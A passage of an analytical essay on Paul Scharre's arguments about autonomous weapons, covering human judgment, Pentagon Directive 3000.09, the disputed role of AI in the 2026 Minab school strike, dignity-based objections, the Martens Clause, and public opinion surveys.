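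Scharre cites the army psychologist Dave Grossman as evidence that shared responsibility makes killing easier. Grossman relied partly on interviews by the historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 to 20 per cent of American riflemen in the Second World War fired at the enemy, compared with nearly 100 per cent of machine-gun crews. Grossman's explanation is that each member of a crew could tell himself that he was only feeding in the ammunition or only aiming where someone else had pointed. Scharre fears that a person who launches an autonomous weapon could likewise feel that the weapon did the killing.

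Historians strongly doubt Marshall's figures, which Scharre repeats without a caveat. In 1988 Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no sign of the calculations he would have needed. An officer who had accompanied Marshall did not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. The moral buffer may still be real, but these figures can't show how large it is.

Scharre also overstates the point when he calls the moral pain of killing "the only check on the worst horrors of war". In chapter 20 he says that armies hold back mainly because they fear retaliation, and General Sherman's hatred of war did not stop him from devastating the American South. A better example of moral pain restraining war is the end of the Gulf War in 1991, when images of American aircraft bombing retreating Iraqi troops helped persuade President George H. W. Bush to stop early. Bush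 had not chosen the targets, which suggests that leaders and the public can feel this pain, not just the people who fire.

### Why the accountability gap does not settle the matter

The accountability gap Bonnie Docherty describes is about whom a court can punish, and Scharre doesn't think it determines whether a person must choose each target. International humanitarian law doesn't require an individual to answer for every death in war, though states are responsible for what their armed forces do.

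The USS Vincennes's shootdown of the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 shows the difficulty. People were in control throughout. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. Scharre does not count the shootdown as a war crime, because nobody intended to kill civilians. The United States paid compensation only in 1996, to settle a case that Iran had brought before the International Court of Justice, and admitted no fault. Charles Dunlap concludes that anyone troubled by such gaps is objecting to "the fundamental precepts of criminal law", whatever the weapon.

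This is a good answer to the claim that a human in the loop guarantees accountability. But the case is also a problem for Scharre, because human judgment did not protect the passengers even though the crew had better information than they acted on.

### Whether the principle is too vague

Scharre has been relaxed about the wording. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017) he told diplomats that it mattered little whether they spoke of "meaningful", "appropriate" or "necessary" human control, as long as they went on exploring what the terms meant. He wanted them to start from the human because technology changes too fast for rules based on it. An essay he wrote for the Red Cross, excerpted in CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), asks which decisions people should keep even if machines could make them. The question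 was still open when Sauer (2021) interviewed him under the title *What degree of human involvement should there be in the use of force?*

Scharre helped to write Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version, as the U.S. Department of Defense summarises it, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't say what level is appropriate. According to Lawfare, many people, even inside the department, wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons, when it only sends some of the more autonomous ones to an extra review by senior officials. The deputy secretary can waive most of that review for "urgent military need". After the 2023 revision, Breaking Defense inferred from a Pentagon statement that either no weapon had yet qualified for the review or any that did had received a waiver.

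Officials can also think the directive requires more than it does. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", but the directive does not require this.

Even this wording may not last. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a former marine, warned the defence secretary that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into its draft of the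 annual defence bill. If the bill passes with that language, the phrase would be harder to remove, but its meaning would still be imprecise.

Scharre's three requirements are stricter than the directive's phrase. They rule out a weapon that searches for targets for months, or one whose user knows nothing about the area it will search. He admits that how much a person must know, and how tight the bounds must be, is "open for debate". He compares the principle with proportionality, which is also open to interpretation but still gives lawyers a standard for judging an attack. The comparison is fair, but armies can often argue their way around proportionality.

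### Approving what a machine recommends

Weapons that are not autonomous pose a harder test for Scharre's case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a primary school in Minab. It killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The Washington Post (2026) and others reported that a preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data.

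AI's part in the strike is disputed. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said Maven, a program that combines data and supports targeting decisions, helped to identify top-priority targets in the campaign. That doesn't show that Maven proposed the school as a target. In March, Chatham House noted in *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) that nobody had confirmed whether planners used AI for this strike, and quoted the American commander's assurance that humans "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Former military officials have blamed people rather than software, but Opinio Juris refers to reports that AI systems played a role in the operation.

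*US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (The New Arab, 2026) relays the most specific account, which comes from three sources who spoke to CNN. They said that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the alerts were in the Pentagon's targeting platform itself. Scharre blames the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft on too much trust in automation, which is common among people who work with it. If CNN's sources are right, the fault at Minab was nearly the reverse, because people in a hurry disregarded what the software showed them.

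Either way, a person's approval was not enough. The strike failed Scharre's requirement for specific information, because the intelligence on the site was years out of date. The F-15E crew over Serbia had also started with bad coordinates, but the weapons officer had a live picture and could still turn the weapon away. A person who approves a machine's recommendation exercises judgment in any useful sense only if they have enough information and time to discover that it is wrong. Scharre says much the same when he asks for training, clear displays and a culture in which operators feel responsible, none of which is easy to write into a treaty.

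American forces struck some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or one every 86 seconds, which raises doubts about whether people had time to check them. The average alone proves little, because many people work in parallel and may have checked targets long before the strikes. But witnesses told Congress in September that AI is shortening the time people have to intervene, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the rules to the stage at which people choose targets, which Scharre takes for granted when he sorts weapons into three kinds.

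The Minab strike also raises doubts about his reply to the accountability gap, which relies on states to answer for their mistakes. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Tech Policy Press's *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* reports that, after 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly killed civilians, the Pentagon said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without records of AI use, an investigator would struggle to establish what the person who approved a strike had decided.

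## His assessment of the arguments from dignity and public conscience

Scharre's case for human judgment is mostly about the people who kill, while many supporters of a ban focus on the victims. They hold that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, whatever the outcome. In chapter 17, Scharre calls this "an unusual, almost bizarre critique".

### What the dignity argument claims

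Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School in New York, co-founded a group that called for a ban on autonomous weapons years before the issue was widely known. He told Scharre that the most fundamental moral question about these weapons is "the question of human dignity and human rights". *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* quotes a 2012 article in which he wrote that "we cannot accept an automated system making the decision to take a human life". He compares autonomous weapons to torture and slavery, which he considers evil in themselves. He grants that torturing a terrorist who knows where a bomb is might save lives, but thinks it would still be wrong. His objection would therefore stand even if Ron Arkin were right that machines would kill fewer civilians.

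Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. His 2013 call for national moratoria did much to start the international debate. He told Scharre that it was "arbitrary for a decision to be taken based on an algorithm", because programmers cannot foresee the circumstances of each killing and so nobody has considered whether this particular person should die. Elsewhere Heyns wrote that "death by algorithm" treats people like "pests or objects", a phrase that Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes on an ICRC blog.

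According to Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Heyns also argued that a person facing a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity. Heyns added that the people in whose name the machine kills lose some of their own dignity, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

### The Holy See's version

In November 2013, before the Geneva talks began, the Holy See's representative, Archbishop Tomasi (2013), told CCW members that autonomous weapons and drones raised questions of "grave ethical concern". The Holy See set out grounds for a prohibition in a 2016 working paper, which is included in a collection by the Caritas in Veritate Foundation (2021). In Geneva in August 2024, the Holy See (2024) repeated what Pope Francis had told the G7 leaders: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." A year later the Holy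 See (2025) backed the UN secretary-general's call for a treaty prohibiting the weapons.

Pope Leo XIV raised the issue in his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, in May 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) notes that both popes argue that leaving lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and shields leaders from the moral weight of what they do. Silverman's *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026) reports that in late October Leo urged the governments about to meet in Geneva to move towards a ban.

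The Holy See submitted its latest document, a position paper of 19 November 2026, to the CCW review conference. In it, the Holy See says that AI has made war more impersonal, partly by "reducing victims to data", as quoted in Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026). It argues that machines can only calculate, whereas moral judgment "involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognizing others as people". It asks for a binding agreement and, in the meantime, a moratorium. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it also wants a specific prohibition on weapons that target human beings or are likely to kill or injure people by accident.

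Only part of this depends on dignity. The paper also warns that opposing algorithms could interact and escalate a conflict out of control, which is similar to Scharre's "flash war". In February a Vatican representative said that when weapons become the combatants, "the burden of responsibility" disappears and war becomes easier to start (Crux, *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development*, 2026). Scharre could share these concerns even if he rejected everything the Holy See says about victims.

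### Scharre's reply

Scharre first argues from history that soldiers have never owed their enemies a dignified death, and that drowning in a sinking ship or burning alive in an explosion is not dignified. If dignity were the test, he writes, the most ethical way to fight would be with swords, face to face.

He then argues that an autonomous weapon changes only how the specific target is chosen. A person still launches the weapon, and the bullet or bomb kills in the same way. He doesn't see how this change could matter to the victim, who is dead in any case. The family may be unable to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Even when a person did, relatives usually can't ask whether that person stopped to weigh the value of the life. A sailor who fires a cruise missile may have only a set of coordinates from someone looking at satellite intelligence.

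Scharre adds that killing is often at its worst when it is personal. The Khmer Rouge murdered two million Cambodians at close quarters, and in Rwanda some 800,000 people were killed, mostly Tutsis by Hutus. He asks whether it is really more comforting to know that a loved one died because somebody hated his ethnic group than because a machine calculated that his death would shorten the war.

Heyns told the UN that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter". Scharre thinks this already describes much of war. He concludes that the objection is to war itself, and that calling automated killing uniquely wrong is "largely a matter of taste".

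The comparison with genocide is the weakest part of this reply. It shows that a human decision doesn't guarantee respect for the victim, but Asaro doesn't need to claim that it does. He can accept that the killers in Rwanda violated human dignity far more gravely than any drone and still hold that soldiers should decide whom to kill. Scharre also compares a hateful person with an objective machine, although hateful people could program a machine too.

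### When dignity costs lives

Kenneth Anderson, the law professor who advised Scharre on what counts as an attack, objects to putting dignity above lives. He imagines an army that has a more accurate autonomous weapon but refuses to use it. The army would have to tell the people it killed by mistake that they could have lived, but that using the weapon would have offended their dignity.

Heyns acknowledged to Scharre that if autonomous weapons proved better at sparing civilians, supporters of a ban would have to ask whether dignity and accountability were important enough to justify giving up a weapon that saves lives. He said he didn't know the answer.

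The conflict may not arise as often as Anderson suggests. In chapter 16 Scharre observes that a robot can hold its fire in an unclear situation because no soldier's life is at risk, and that this advantage comes from removing the soldier, however much autonomy the robot has. An army could therefore use accurate robots and still have a person approve each target. Anderson's dilemma remains where nobody can reach the weapon in time, or where the machine chooses better than a person would. Asaro's principle would forbid the machine from deciding even in those cases, though nobody has shown how common they are.

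### Whether the reply misses the point

C. Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who studies military ethics at the US Army War College, thinks Scharre answers the wrong question. In *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge, he writes that the worry is about what people owe one another when they decide to kill, not whether a robot inflicts a more horrible death. Drawing on Immanuel Kant and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, he argues that only moral agents can give respect. Someone who kills respectfully, in this sense, knows that the target is a person and considers reasons not to kill them.

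Pfaff compares an autonomous weapon to a machine that passes judgment in court. The machine might consider more evidence than a human judge, but it couldn't put itself in the defendant's place and ask whether it would have done the same. Letting it decide the case would seem wrong even if its verdict were correct.

This is a good objection to most of Scharre's reply, which is about how the victim dies and what the family can find out. A wrong can occur without anyone noticing it. Scharre's own reaction to the life-support algorithm also shows that he cares how people reach a decision, not only what the result is. He needs to explain why an enemy soldier's life doesn't deserve similar consideration.

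Scharre would probably answer that soldiers have never received it. But the law of war does recognise an enemy as a person in one important respect, by letting him surrender. Scharre points out in chapter 16 that the custom of accepting surrender is thousands of years old and that the 1907 Hague Convention forbids armies to declare that they will take no prisoners. Sparrow argues that recognising surrender means recognising an intention. White flags and raised arms are easy to detect, but some soldiers fake them. A machine would soon be useless if it held its fire at every such signal, but it would kill people illegally if it disregarded too many.

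There may be no tradition of dignified death in war, but there is an old one of giving the enemy a way to stop being a target. That tradition supports Heyns's point about appealing to the enemy's humanity, though mainly for weapons that target people at close range. A soldier can't surrender to a cruise missile either, and the law doesn't require an attacker to offer a chance to surrender first.

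Pfaff nevertheless ends up more permissive than Scharre. He concedes that a fighter hit by a bomb does not know whether a person or a machine chose him, so for combatants the difference doesn't seem to matter much. For civilians he borrows a test from the political theorist Arthur Applbaum, under which following a principle that sometimes helps a person and never harms that person can count as acting for that person's sake. Pfaff argues that if using machines reduces killings caused by rage or fatigue, it can itself show respect. He calls demands to eliminate or strictly reduce such weapons "off base".

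But "never" is a hard standard to meet. The girl who scouted Scharre's sniper team in Afghanistan would have been worse off facing a robot that shot every lawful target, even if such robots led to fewer deaths overall.

### Whose dignity is at stake

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two researchers at German universities, reach the opposite conclusion to Pfaff's. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), they urge campaigners to put dignity first. The usual argument, that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, may fail as the technology improves. It also implies that autonomous weapons are acceptable as long as they kill only soldiers. They reject that implication because an algorithm reduces any victim, soldier or civilian, to a data point.

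In reply to the view that "when you are dead, you are dead", they cite Asaro and say that a death nobody meaningfully decided on is arbitrary, which matters to the person dying. They think it matters even more to the society that does the killing, which may lose touch with humanitarian norms once none of its soldiers has killing on their conscience.

Scharre largely agrees with Heyns's concern about society, writing that it "gets some traction", and his own argument about the moral burden of killing depends on it. Sharkey describes a distinction between the duties of those who kill and the rights of those they target. In these terms, Scharre accepts a duty to take responsibility for killing, but he doesn't think the enemy has a right to a human decision.

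Under Scharre's legal argument, a commander could fulfil a duty by carefully judging one attack that includes many targets. If every victim had a right to a human decision, somebody would have to consider each of them individually. A commander using a weapon that attacks groups of soldiers might therefore meet Scharre's standard and still fail Asaro's.

### Doubts about the concept of dignity

In her ICRC blog post, Pop questions what dignity means. If it rests on people's capacity to govern their own actions, as Kant thought, then every weapon that kills them violates it. If it rests instead on the high rank of human beings, then perhaps a lesser thing shouldn't kill them, but then a death from a virus would also be an affront. The second objection is less persuasive, because Asaro objects to delegating the decision to kill, and nobody delegates that decision to a virus.

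Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, raises a more practical problem in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous and remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only its operators will know whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker admits that a violation can be real without being visible, just as a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if he is never caught. But he thinks such hidden violations are an awkward basis for rules that self-interested states are supposed to obey. Scharre's own doubts about verification show that this is a problem for any ban on autonomous weapons, not only one based on dignity.

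Baker adds that the modern idea of human dignity is recent and distinctly Western. China's written submissions to the UN expert group made nearly all the standard objections to autonomous weapons but left out dignity. Rosert and Sauer respond to complaints that dignity is vague by arguing that the laws of war depend on "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering", which are also vague.

Heller (2023) objects that many of these arguments depend on a picture of the human soldier as someone who sees accurately, reasons well and isn't swayed by anger or fear. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, especially in combat. Scharre likewise insists on comparing machines with war as people actually fight it. This is a strong answer to anyone who expects human soldiers to be reliably merciful, but a weaker one to Asaro, who thinks a person should decide even if that person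 is likely to decide badly.

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, supports a ban but criticises the dignity argument. She concludes that autonomous weapons compromise human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that people disagree too much about what dignity means for it to be the only argument for a ban. She gives the example of a South Korean university whose president, facing a boycott by AI researchers, promised to do no research "counter to human dignity". The promise sounded good, but Sharkey points out that it didn't make clear what work the university would give up.

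Sharkey thinks the most convincing reason for a ban is that machines can't reliably recognise civilians or judge proportionality, and she sees no good reason to expect that they will learn to. Rosert and Sauer wanted to avoid depending on this kind of prediction. Their caution looks wise given how fast AI has advanced since 2019, though better recognition of people and objects wouldn't by itself give a machine moral judgment. Sharkey's advice to combine several arguments is safer than relying on one.

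### The Martens Clause

Some campaigners make a legal argument that doesn't require a definition of dignity. The Martens Clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience" in cases for which the law has no specific rule. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch believes the clause justifies a ban.

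In chapter 16 Scharre calls the Martens Clause, which appeals to the public conscience, "a thin reed to lean on". Nobody has ever used it to ban a weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether it is an independent rule, since some read it only as a reminder that customary law still applies, meaning the unwritten law that grows out of what states do. Scharre also asks whether the conscience that counts is that of the American public, the Chinese public or all of humanity.

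Rosert and Sauer share some of this caution, although they want a ban. They think arguing from the clause is worthwhile, but that it draws campaigners back into legal disputes when the moral objection should come first.

### What the surveys found

Two American political scientists have tried to measure the public conscience with surveys. In 2013 Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts asked Americans about "the trend towards using completely autonomous robotic weapons in war". Fifty-five per cent were somewhat or strongly opposed, 26 per cent were in favour, and the rest were unsure. Opposition was stronger among serving soldiers and veterans, so civilian squeamishness is unlikely to explain it.

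Michael Horowitz published a more complicated result in 2016. When he asked about autonomous weapons without giving any context, 48 per cent of respondents were opposed and 38 per cent were in favour. When respondents read that the weapons were more effective and helped to protect friendly troops, support rose to 60 per cent and opposition fell to 27 per cent. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience.

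His survey shows how people respond if the promised benefits are real, but not whether they are. It is still evidence against the idea that most people object on principle. Someone who thinks these weapons are wrong in the way torture is wrong should oppose them whether or not they protect troops. Yet only 27 per cent were opposed after hearing of both benefits, and some of them may have had other reasons, such as a fear of accidents.

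Scharre also warns that the wording of a question can sway the answer, and that films have already shaped what people imagine. He says someone mentions the Terminator in nine out of ten serious conversations he has about autonomous weapons, whether at the Pentagon or the UN.

Polls have also found opposition outside the United States. Rosert and Sauer cite a 2018 YouGov poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI, and they read international polls as showing that resistance was growing. All of these polls predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so they can't show how people judge such weapons after years of news about drone warfare.

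### Conscience as more than opinion

Asaro doubts that any poll could settle the question, because "conscience" has a moral meaning that "opinion" lacks. He thinks a society discovers its conscience through public discussion, scholarship, art, individual reflection and collective action. Scharre finds this approach more comprehensive than a survey but notes that it rules out any single measure. That makes a claim about the public conscience hard to disprove and hard to use against a government that disagrees. Horowitz responded that "the bar for claiming to speak for humanity should be high".

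Steve Goose, also of Human Rights Watch, offered Scharre a more practical test. He said the public conscience is clearest when citizens press their governments so hard that politicians have to act. Scharre takes this seriously because activists and sympathetic governments brought about the bans on land mines and cluster munitions without needing a court to interpret the Martens Clause. In 2018 he thought it was too early to tell, by this measure, whether the public conscience opposed autonomous weapons.

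Christian, Buddhist and Muslim groups have since joined a 2023 statement against "killer robots". Silverman reports that in August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross committee warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), published on the committee's blog that month, drew on the pope's encyclical to argue for a treaty against weapons designed to target people. The dignity argument supports such a treaty more strongly than it supports a comprehensive ban, since a drone that attacks an uncrewed radar makes no decision about anyone's life unless people are nearby.

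In May 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 130 states that supported a binding instrument to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, which it co-founded, counted 98 in November, so the two groups probably used different criteria. Neither count is evidence that citizens forced their governments to take a position, which Goose's test requires. Some governments may support an instrument for strategic reasons, as Scharre suspected the early supporters of a ban did.
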